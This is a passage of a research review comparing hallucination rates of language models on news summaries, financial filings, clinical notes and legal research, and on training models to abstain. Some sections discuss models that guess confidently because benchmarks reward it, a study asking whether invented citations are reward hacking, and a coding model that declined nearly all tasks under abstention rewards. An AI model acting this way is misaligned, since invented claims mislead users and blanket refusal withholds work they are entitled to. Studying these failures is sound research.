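Some small models may have low hallucination rates because they copy more from the source. The evidence comes from pruning, which removes some of a trained model's parameters so that it needs fewer computing resources. Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, found that pruned models hallucinated less than the originals. The pruned models' summaries also shared more words with the source, which the researchers suggested as a possible reason.

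Copying leaves fewer opportunities to distort the source, and a detector is probably less likely to flag a sentence that closely matches the source. But the models in that study are now old, and a pruned large model differs from one that was small from the start. Copying also doesn't prevent every error, since Tarnbrook's $268.0 million was copied exactly but misplaced.

Summary length is easier to test, because Vectara's old ranking lists it. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote 65 words on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 98. If errors were equally likely in every stretch of text, writing at Claude's length would raise Gemini's rate from 0.7% to about 1.1%. Claude's actual rate was 4.4%, so length explains only a small part of the difference. GPT-4o and o3 both averaged 78 words, but their rates were 1.5% and 6.8%. Finix had the lowest rate in August 2025 with summaries of 87 words, longer than those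 of many models that did worse.

Summary length could matter more on the new set. Google DeepMind puts 32,000 tokens at roughly 20,000 words, so Vectara's 20% limit would allow a summary of about 4,000 words for the longest articles. One model might write a paragraph where another writes several pages, and each extra claim is another chance for error. Anyone using the new ranking should check average summary length before concluding that one model is less prone to error.

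A third explanation is that more capable models draw more inferences. Given the Tarnbrook release, such a model might write that revenue grew 6% or that the Industrial segment contributed 65% of it. Both inferences are valid, but they break Vectara's rule, and a detector that handles arithmetic poorly may flag them. A model that only repeats the two revenue figures avoids the problem, although many readers would find its summary less helpful.

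Suppose that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3 Pro both actually hallucinate in 3% of summaries and that the detector catches 90% of the bad ones. Such false flags would then explain the whole gap between the published rates of 3.3% and 13.6% only if the detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of Flash-Lite's good summaries and 11% of Gemini 3 Pro's. A difference that large seems unlikely, so at least some of the gap is probably real. But a smaller difference in false flags, combined with longer summaries, could explain a good part of it. Outsiders can't check the flagged summaries against their sources because the articles are private.

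On FACTS Grounding, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Flash by four points and GPT-5 beat GPT-5 mini by eleven, which supports the idea that the task matters. Cheng and colleagues did not include Finix or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which lead Vectara's leaderboard, so their results don't show how those models would do. FACTS Grounding also penalises answers that miss the point of a request, and larger models are probably better at meeting varied requests. A small model that does well at plain summaries may not do as well when an analyst asks it to compare two segments or explain a change in guidance.

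### Does reasoning make summaries less faithful?

Evidence is mixed on whether reasoning makes models hallucinate more. Reasoning models had high hallucination rates at Vectara's launch. While reasoning about a text, a model may produce connections and background details that it then includes in the summary. But the University of Hong Kong found that reasoning models avoided hallucinations better than general-purpose ones, and reasoning models also lead the FaithJudge and FACTS Grounding rankings.

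Comparing different developers' models can't separate reasoning from everything else that differs between them. The old set offers some closer comparisons, between models that share a base or are the same model with a different setting:

| Without extended reasoning | Rate | Words | With extended reasoning | Rate | Words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | 88 | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% | 77 |
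| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 68 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% | 202 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | 60 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1.8% | 73 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4% | 98 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 4.5% | 100 |

DeepSeek-R1 had by far the clearest increase in hallucinations. Its summaries were shorter than V3's, but roughly 119 of them contained hallucinations, compared with roughly 32 of V3's. Qwen's reasoning model also did much worse, but its summaries were three times as long. The extra length alone would have raised the hallucination rate from 3.0% to about 9%, accounting for a little under half of the increase. The differences for Gemini and Claude are small enough to be due to chance.

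Claude 3.7 Sonnet provides the best test of the effect of reasoning, because the same model can run with it on or off, and its hallucination rate was almost the same either way. The o3-mini result supports this, since Vectara ran that model at high reasoning effort and its rate was still only 0.8%. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ differ from their counterparts in training as well as in how much they write before answering. Most likely, some methods of training models to reason make them less faithful, perhaps by rewarding correct final answers without rewarding closeness to a source, while extra reasoning by itself does little harm to short summaries.

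The old set consists mostly of short news articles, which leave little to reason about, so a setting that is harmless there could still matter on a long filing. The Hong Kong result is weaker evidence for reasoning than it appears, because the overall score includes factual questions, and reasoning may have helped mainly with those.

### Family, size and version

The old set includes enough sizes of several models to show how hallucination rates change as the models grow. The figures below are the share of summaries that contain a hallucination, and B stands for billions of parameters.

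| Version | Rates from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 1B: 20.7%, 3B: 7.9%, 11B: 5.5%, 90B: 4.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B: 5.4%, 70B: 5.0%, 405B: 3.9% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 25.2%, 1.5B: 15.8%, 3B: 7.0%, 7B: 2.8%, 14B: 4.2%, 32B: 3.0%, 72B: 4.3% |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B: 3.7%, 1.7B: 4.4%, 4B: 2.7%, 8B: 3.0%, 14B: 2.2%, 32B: 2.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 5.3%, 4B: 3.7%, 12B: 2.8%, 27B: 3.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | nano: 2.0%, mini: 2.2%, full size: 2.0% |

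Size made a big difference among the smallest Llama and Qwen2.5 models, but little difference above about 7 billion parameters. When hallucination rates are around 3%, two models tested on 831 documents need to differ by about 1.6 percentage points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so most of the differences among the larger models could be due to chance. The success of small models is therefore less surprising. Beyond a modest size the models are nearly level, so differences in style or length can put a small model ahead even if it is no better at summarising a short text.

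A model's version often matters more than its size. Qwen2.5-0.5B hallucinated in 25.2% of summaries, while its slightly larger successor, Qwen3-0.6B, did so in 3.7%, a lower rate than Qwen2.5-72B. The rate fell from 16.3% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 4.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 9.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.8% for Gemini 2.0 Pro.

Newer versions are not always more faithful, however. DeepSeek's hallucination rate rose from 2.4% for V2.5 to 3.9% for V3 and 8.0% for the March 2025 update of V3, although V3.2 was later among the leaders on Vectara's new set. In FACTS Grounding, GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro scored five points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both successors may well be better at other things. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, had the highest average across the four FACTS benchmarks, which also test memory, web search and images.

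A model's family, such as Gemini or Qwen, therefore does not reliably predict its faithfulness. A bank that has tested one version on its own documents should repeat the test before switching to the next, even if the developer calls it a routine upgrade.

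## Error rates on financial, medical and legal documents

Model rankings from general tests hold only partly on professional documents. Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which did well on news articles and mixed documents, also make few errors on annual reports. But OpenAI's o4-mini, which came last on FACTS Grounding, invents fewer figures than GPT-4.1 when a financial question has no answer. Each test on professional documents measures a different kind of error, and none covers every leading model.

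### Recovering hidden figures

FAITH tests whether a model can work out a figure in an annual report from the rest of the document. Zhang and colleagues took sentences from the management discussion, hid one figure at a time and asked the model to restore it. For example, if the hidden figure were Tarnbrook's revenue growth, the model would have to find both years' revenue and calculate the 6%. The prompt includes the tables, the sentence introducing each table, and the sentences just before and after the one with the gap. It also specifies whether the answer is a percentage or an amount, since "revenue rose by 6%" and "revenue rose by $23.3 million" would both be correct.

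The first set is the 300 figures that financial experts had judged recoverable. The table below shows the share that five of the 16 models restored correctly, by type of reasoning.

| Model | Copy one cell (212 figures) | Compare one metric (58) | Combine two metrics (22) | Three or more metrics (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.7% | 91.4% | 95.5% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.2% | 93.1% | 81.8% | 37.5% |
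| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 87.9% | 72.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.7% | 34.5% | 45.5% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.0% | 36.2% | 31.8% | 0.0% |

Accuracy generally falls as the model has to combine more figures, and it falls much sooner for the weaker models. Qwen3-32B copied four out of five cells correctly but got only a third of the simple comparisons right. The last column is weak evidence because it covers only eight figures, so 75.0% means six were correct and 37.5% means three were.

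In one of the hardest cases, the models had to work out a hidden figure, the $20.2 million a property fund paid for a 90% interest in a venture. The venture had bought a shopping centre for $62.1 million. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 ignored the mortgage and took 90% of the price, answering $55.9 million. Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the whole mortgage at $39.7 million, using a table that gave the reporting company's share of the debt ($7.2 million) and its ownership (18.1%). It subtracted the mortgage from the price and took 90% of the remaining $22.4 million, which gave the correct figure. Both answers would have looked plausible in a summary.

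The second set is larger, with 2,406 figures from the filings of 453 companies in the S&P 500. Claude Sonnet 4 restored 95.6% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91.9% and GPT-4.1 89.2%. Gemma 3 12B came last with 15.2%. On this set, the best models did not get steadily worse as the tasks became more complex. Gemini, for example, scored 91.8% on copied cells and 96.3% on calculations from two metrics.

The way Zhang and colleagues built this set may explain part of the difference. They kept a figure only if GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all judged it recoverable, which probably removed many difficult cases. In the expert-labelled set, the same rule would have dropped 24 of the 300 recoverable figures. It would also have kept 11 figures that the experts considered unrecoverable, about 4% of all those kept. If the larger set has a similar share, even a perfect model would score only about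 96%, which is roughly what Claude already scores.

Claude's lead over Gemini on this set also comes from Gemini more often failing the check on units such as dollars or percentages. Gemini gave the right value for 97.8% of the figures, against 95.8% for Claude. A missing dollar sign is less serious than a wrong number. Weaker models often made errors of scale. Llama 3.3 70B might write "$150" for "$150 million", and correcting these errors would have raised its score from 37.0% to 57.7%.

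### Does specialising in finance help?

*FINTRUST* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared three models trained specifically for finance with eight general-purpose models. The finance models were Fin-R1 and DianJin-R1, both based on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, and XuanYuan-FinX1, based on Llama 3.1 70B.

Their hallucination test asked 1,000 questions about financial text and tables from which they had removed the numbers needed for an answer. The correct reply was "None", and any figure the model gave instead counted as a hallucination. A separate test asked 800 questions that required calculations from much longer documents, and GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers.

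| Model | Gave a figure when there was no answer | Calculated correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.9% | 61.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.5% | 55.9% |
| o4-mini | 21.5% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.7% | 57.8% |
| DianJin-R1 (finance) | 25.3% | 39.2% |
| Fin-R1 (finance) | 28.7% | 32.4% |
| XuanYuan-FinX1 (finance) | 31.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.6% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.9% | 63.9% |
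| Llama 4 Maverick | 38.5% | 59.0% |

The models rank quite differently in the two columns. Qwen3 invented the fewest figures but was the worst of the general-purpose models at calculation, while GPT-4.1 mini was among the best at calculation but invented twice as many figures as Qwen3. Most models also labelled nearly all their invented figures as certain. DeepSeek-V3, for example, invented a figure and labelled it certain in 21.4% of cases, but labelled it uncertain in only 0.1%, so asking the model how sure it was would have caught almost none of these errors.

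The finance models ranked in the middle on hallucination, behind five general-purpose models. Two of them ranked last at calculation, but they were much smaller than most of the other models. Hu and colleagues did not test the models the finance versions were built on, so their results can't show whether the extra training helped or hurt.

Fin-R1 looks better in *Fin-RATE*, which gave 17 models the relevant passages from SEC filings. It answered 57.5% of questions about a single document correctly and completely, the highest share of any model, compared with 43.0% for GPT-5 with web search. However, its lead came from omitting less information, and 17.8% of its answers contained a factual error or contradiction, compared with 15.4% for GPT-5.

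Fin-R1 gave fully correct answers to only 3.3% of the questions that compared companies, and 59.9% of its answers contained factual errors. For GPT-5, the figures were 43.6% and 28.6%. Human experts got 82.7% of these questions right. On questions that followed one company over several years, Fin-R1 got only 9.7% right. The benchmark's designers suggest that finance training relies on single documents and teaches models to fill gaps with familiar financial patterns.

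In *RealFin*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness with exam questions. They removed an assumption that a question needed, such as the accounting standard, and checked whether models noticed. The five models they classed as finance-specific did worst overall, both on these questions and on the complete ones, but some of these models had only 7 billion parameters. DianJin-R1-32B, a larger finance model which they classed as a reasoning model, scored 88.3% on the English questions with missing information, close to the 89.6% scored by the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

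The finance models' size and age therefore explain at least some of their poor results. Firms still have little reason to choose them for summarising filings, since general-purpose models have matched or beaten them on most of these tests and perform far better when given several documents at once.

### Newer models on annual reports

*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested 20 models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini as well as several open-weight models. Each model answered the same six questions, on topics such as total revenue, cash flows and business segments, about each of 495 annual reports from 22 countries. Every model received the same five passages from the report. The results replace those of a 2025 edition that tested 11 models, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy and the lowest hallucination rate.

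In the new edition, the most accurate models and the ones that invent least are no longer the same. These figures leave out questions for which the five passages did not contain enough information:

| Model | Correct answers | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (open-weight) | 83.5% | 0.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 0.08% |
| Grok 4.1 | 80.9% | 5.2% |
| Mistral 3 (open-weight) | 81.3% | 13.0% |
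| GPT-4o | 69.2% | 4.5% |
| Human annotators | 82.8% | 2.8% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most accurate, at 88.4%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 86.7%. The hallucination rate was 1.7% for Gemini 3 Pro and 2.3% for GPT-5.2.

Spörer defines the hallucination rate as a share of claims, but the lowest rates match whole numbers of answers. Gemini's 0.08% is two of the 2,392 questions with sufficient passages, and Kimi's 0.13% is three, so the two models differ by only one answer and are effectively level.

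Rates this low also depend on a narrow definition of hallucination. If a model takes a real number from the passages but gives it the wrong label or year, the test counts the answer as incorrect but not as a hallucination. Tarnbrook's Medical revenue of $268.0 million would not have counted as a hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave incorrect or incomplete answers to 23.4% of the questions, and some of those would be unfaithful under a broader definition.

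Another problem is that the models had different judges. Claude Opus 4.6 graded 16 of them, including itself, and the later Claude Opus 4.8 graded the other four: Kimi K2.6, Qwen3-Max, GLM-4.7 and ERNIE 5.1. Those four have the lowest hallucination rates after Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because the later judge was more lenient about what counts as invented. Other judges agreed with 89% to 94% of the grades in a sample of 100 answers, which makes a large error in the accuracy scores unlikely, but a sample that small can't confirm hallucination rates below 1%.

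Even strong models failed on unfamiliar formats. Only two of the 20 models gave the correct 2023 revenue growth for Bajaj Finance, an Indian lender whose report uses several tables and varying fiscal-year conventions. Six, including both Claude models and GPT-5.2, invented a figure.

### Whole investment memos

In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to everyday summarising. They gave four models the official documents for 30 companies in each of 12 quarters and asked for memos of 900 to 1,200 words based only on those documents. A program then split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with the same documents. It labelled a claim "refuted" only if the evidence directly contradicted it.

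| Model | Claims per memo | Refuted claims | Memos with a refuted claim | Refuted claims in each affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 1.77% | 36.9% | 3.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.8 | 1.28% | 40.6% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 40.3% | 1.41 |
| qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 41.1% | 1.54 |

About two in five memos from each model contained at least one contradicted claim. With 360 memos per model, the differences between models in this share could easily be due to chance.

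GPT-5.5 had the highest rate of refuted claims because its errors came in clusters. If they had been independent, about 68% of its memos would have contained at least one. Instead, 25 memos had six or more, while no other model had more than one such memo. A third of its refuted claims wrongly stated that the company had not disclosed something. One memo on Home Depot, for instance, listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three places, although the earnings release gave an increase of 0.8%. Without errors of this kind, GPT-5.5's rate would be 1.19%, the same as Qwen's.

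These rates leave out claims that the program could neither support nor contradict, such as an invented cause. Luo and colleagues label these claims "unverified", and they accounted for 5.2% of GPT-5.5's claims and 10.6% of Claude's. If all of them were hallucinations, the total rate would be 7.0% for GPT-5.5 and 11.8% for Claude, so GPT-5.5 would have the lower rate instead of Claude. The true totals are probably lower, because the program sometimes fails to find evidence that exists.

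Human reviewers confirmed that 94% of a sample of 200 refuted claims were errors, so most of the errors the program flagged are real. Luo and colleagues report no result for a similar check of the claims that the program passed, so the number of errors it missed is unknown. They also did not test Gemini.

### Open financial questions

*AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models on a different task, in which each model searched for its own sources. It used 230 real user requests, such as one for an analysis of the toy company Pop Mart. It tested 18 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model and gives it tools. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and Kimi K3.

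The share of responses with at least one hallucinated claim ranged from 0.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 47.0% for the worst combination of model and harness. Hallucinated claims made up between 0.03% and 2.38% of all claims. The four GPT models that ran on OpenAI's Codex harness each hallucinated in at most 3.1% of responses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running on the Pi harness, hallucinated in 41.7%, even though it had the best score before the researchers checked its facts. Averaged over all combinations, the share of responses with a hallucination rose from 12.2% for simple look-ups to 19.6% for the most complex requests.

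This test counts a claim as hallucinated only if nothing the model retrieved supports it and outside evidence contradicts it, so true statements from memory are acceptable. That suits open questions, but it makes some models look more reliable as summarisers than they are. Another 14.8% of GPT-6 Astra's claims were true but had no support in what it had retrieved. In a summary of a filing, these would be statements that the filing doesn't support.

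When Zhou and colleagues ran three models on the same three harnesses, the choice of harness explained 28.6% of the variation in the share of true but unsupported claims, while the choice of model explained 8.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 used no tools in 56.5% of its responses on Codex, compared with 9.6% on Anthropic's Claude Code. A bank that tests a model in one harness and deploys it in another may therefore get different results.

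### Clinical notes and legal research

Medical research includes expert judgements of how much harm each error could do, which the financial studies lack. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in notes that a model had written from consultations. The clinicians found hallucinations in 191 sentences (1.47%) and classed 84 of these (44%) as major, meaning that the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

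If errors were independent, about 36% of 30-sentence notes would contain a hallucination and about 18% a major one. The per-sentence rate behind these figures is an average over 18 combinations of prompts and workflows, some of which did much better than others, so it doesn't describe the best available system.

*Faithful by Design (2026)* examines summaries of clinical trials, a related task. One annotator scored 51 pairs of summaries on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for fully faithful. Unsupported claims had the lowest average, 1.55, while the accuracy of numerical results averaged 2.29. This suggests the models added material more often than they misreported results. However, these scores are one annotator's averages, not error rates, so they don't replace the clinicians' figures for notes.

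The best-known measurement in law is Stanford's *Hallucination-Free?* study, in which Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put about 200 questions to commercial research tools that retrieve cases and statutes before answering. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of answers, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Retrieval helped, but it left far more errors than the vendors had implied in their marketing. The products have changed since these tests in 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to which legal tool is best now.

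### Which results can be compared

All the rates in the following table are error rates, so lower is better.

| Source and task | Unit counted | Models | Best | Worst | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: restore hidden figures, larger set | Wrong figures | 16 | 4.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.8%, Gemma 3 12B | 2025 |
| Hu and colleagues: questions with no answer | Answers with an invented figure | 11 | 18.4%, Qwen3-235B | 38.5%, Llama 4 Maverick | 2025 |
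| Hu and colleagues: calculations | Wrong answers | 11 | 36.0%, o4-mini | 67.6%, Fin-R1 | 2025 |
| *Fin-RATE*: questions on one document | Answers with a factual error | 17 | 15.2%, GPT-4.1 | 74.6%, TouchstoneGPT-7B | February 2026 |
| Spörer: questions on annual reports | Answers with invented content | 20 | 0.08%, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0%, Mistral 3 | August 2026 |
| Luo and colleagues: investment memos | Contradicted claims | 4 | 1.17%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.77%, GPT-5.5 | November 2026 |
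| Luo and colleagues: investment memos | Memos with a contradicted claim | 4 | 36.9%, GPT-5.5 | 41.1%, qwen3.8-flash | November 2026 |
| Zhou and colleagues: open requests | Responses with a hallucinated claim | 18 combinations | 0.9%, GPT-6 Astra | 47.0% | November 2026 |
| Asgari and colleagues: clinical notes | Sentences with a hallucination | 18 set-ups | 1.47% on average | – | 2025 |
| Magesh and colleagues: legal research | False or wrongly sourced answers | 3 tools and GPT-4 | 17%, LexisNexis | 43%, GPT-4 | 2025 |

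Rates within a row can be compared because the models took the same test, but rates from different rows mostly can't. For example, the rates for memo claims and clinical sentences are almost the same, but the memo rate doesn't count invented statements that the source doesn't contradict. The two rows on memos and open requests both count whole texts with at least one error, but the models writing memos had to stick to a fixed set of documents, while the others could use whatever they found or remembered. The memo figures are more relevant to a firm that summarises filings.

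It is safer to check whether the same models perform best in different rows. For instance, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were about equal at both restoring hidden figures and doing longer calculations, but Gemini invented far fewer answers when no answer existed.

GPT models have the best result in three rows, but two of those results are weak evidence about the family. *Fin-RATE* tested no Claude or Gemini models, and GPT-5.5's lead on memos could be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's low rate on open requests is better evidence, although its answers could still contain a lot of material that is true but unsupported. Gemini 2.5 has a more consistent record than GPT when given a source text. The Pro version had the lowest hallucination rate on annual reports and the most accurate values in FAITH's larger set, and Flash nearly matched the best model on unanswerable questions. Later versions may not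 match this record, since Gemini 3 Pro hallucinated more than Gemini 2.5 Pro on annual reports, and Gemini 4 was tested only on open requests.

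## When a model should decline to answer

GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 each got 29 of 150 questions about company filings right, according to Fortune (2023). GPT-4-Turbo got 20 wrong and gave no answer to the other 101, while Llama 2 declined only 11% and got about 105 wrong. An analyst would have been much safer with GPT-4-Turbo, even though the two models were equally accurate. Its refusals are an example of abstention, which means giving no answer when there is too little support for one.

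### Why models guess

Models learn facts that recur in their training text, such as the capitals of countries, far better than facts that appear once, such as the birthday of a little-known person. No pattern would let a model work out a birthday it has never seen. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* estimates that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model trained only on that text should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A small company's order backlog from several years ago is probably also a rare fact that a model can't work out from a pattern.

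Models often answer even when they lack the knowledge to do so, which the paper attributes to the way researchers mark tests. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while a refusal earns nothing, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Of ten popular benchmarks in the paper's survey, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. Developers use such scores to choose between versions of a model, which favours versions that guess.

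In a later paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the same researchers (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini scored higher on accuracy even though it made almost four times as many errors.

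They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answers each question twice, judges whether the answers agree, and declines to answer if they don't. The table shows the effect on four models, with the share of wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, normally | Right, with the check | Wrong, normally | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
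| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy would have a reason not to use it.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The remedy in both papers is to take points off for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence level between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is:

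p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its confidence exceeds t. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the 2025 paper misprints this as 2), and 9 points at t = 0.9.

For example, suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to Tarnbrook's quarter having ended on March 31. With t = 0.5, giving the date earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points on average. With t = 0.9, it earns 0.8 − 1.8 = −1 point, so the model should leave the date out.

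Even t = 0.9 is low for a financial summary. To keep 95% of 20-claim summaries free of errors, no more than one claim in 390 could be wrong. That limit implies a penalty of 389 points, and probably no model can estimate its own confidence so finely.

Telling a model about the penalty helps only a little. The four models in the table generally declined more often as the stated penalty rose. But without the agreement check, they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to decline every question. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that 11 leading models responded even less on school mathematics, medical and science questions. With stated penalties of up to 100 points, the models typically declined less than 1% of questions and still got over 10% wrong. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 90% sure" is therefore weak protection.

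*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes adding stated penalties for wrong answers to the main benchmarks, so that models no longer rank lower for abstaining. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that new scoring would change which models developers select, but would change training only where a benchmark is also used as training data.

### Can incentives teach a model when to abstain?

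The main objection to relying on a model to decline is that it has no internal sign of what it doesn't know. *Incentives or Ontology?* (Ackermann and Emanuilov, 2025) argues that a language model only continues text in a statistically plausible way. A low probability for a word shows that the word is unusual in that context, not that the claim is doubtful. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase a model can learn to produce, and no reward can teach it when the phrase is appropriate. The paper concludes that only an external system that checks each claim and blocks those that fail can prevent hallucinations.

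OpenAI says in its summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The paper cites earlier research in which a model's internal activations helped predict whether its answers were right.

When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would count, it almost stopped declining to answer. The share of questions it answered correctly rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, while the share it answered wrongly rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. Only about 9% of the extra answers were right, compared with 43% of those it had given before. The model had mostly been declining questions it was likely to get wrong, which would be hard to explain if it had no usable sign of its own uncertainty.

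The sign is far from perfect, since 57% of the answers GPT-5-mini originally gave when it did not decline were wrong. Ackermann and Emanuilov's recommendation to use an external check is therefore better supported. Their version compares claims with a structured database, and they report that it blocked every false answer. A bank could similarly check figures that a company has tagged in XBRL, but not an invented cause like the recovery in hospital demand.

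It is also uncertain how much of the guessing in current models comes from rewards. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, treats the link as a hypothesis and calls for experiments that assign different rewards at random. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) answers "possibly, but not proven" after an indirect test that put 900 questions to open-weight models at different stages of training. Invented citations rose from 4.8% before the later stages of training to 56.7% after them. But the increase was not largest where the reward explanation predicted, and the models may instead have been following an instruction to supply sources.

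### Training that rewards abstention

Mohamadi and colleagues provide more direct evidence by training small Qwen models with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty for a wrong answer. On logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty almost never declined and got about 15% wrong. With a penalty of 1, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles but only 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

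They got a similar but weaker effect on difficult mathematics problems:

| Penalty during training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | Almost none |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.25% | About 6% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.75% | 34.4% |

The penalty of 1 removed almost half the errors and reduced right answers by only one percentage point. Raising it to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 points but right answers by almost 25, a loss of about seven right answers for each error avoided. That increase is worthwhile only if an error does more than seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

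When a model declines a question, a firm can pass it to another model or to a person. Mohamadi and colleagues passed declined mathematics problems to models trained with successively lower penalties and got 90.0% right. But the last model had no penalty and almost always answered, so most of the remaining 10% were presumably wrong answers rather than declined questions. A bank that wants fewer errors would do better to pass declined questions to a person.

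Rewarding abstention can also make a model useless. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a model learning to write code earned 1 point for a program that passed its tests, 0.1 for declining and nothing for a failed attempt. By the threshold rule, it should have declined only when its chance of success was below 10%. Instead it declined 97.5% of the tasks. It hallucinated on only 1.0% of all tasks but solved only 1.5%.

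Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how this can happen. Once a model declines almost everything, the training signal that could get it answering again nearly vanishes. Meanwhile, its average score rises from below zero towards zero, so the training appears to be working. They propose making the model always answer and state its confidence, rewarding it for accurate confidence, and applying a confidence threshold for answering only when the model is in use. A bank could then require more confidence for an earnings figure than for a product description without retraining the model. However, Mohamadi and colleagues found that when errors were penalised, a model trained to abstain scored better than one that stated its confidence.

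### How often current models guess

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, is the best-known test of whether models guess when they are unsure. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models receive no source or tools, and are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, if the right answer is 24.8, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect.

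The test's hallucination rate covers only the responses that were not correct:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. This gives each incorrect answer a penalty of 1, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. When the test came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with a score of only 4.8, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36. By the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had reached 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the new version dropped the questions that had become too easy.

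The following table shows results from October and November 2026. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate | Accuracy | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% | Probably 68% or more | Probably 19% or less |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% | About 65% | About 17% |
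| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% | About 59% | About 5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% | Below 50% | 2% to 4% |

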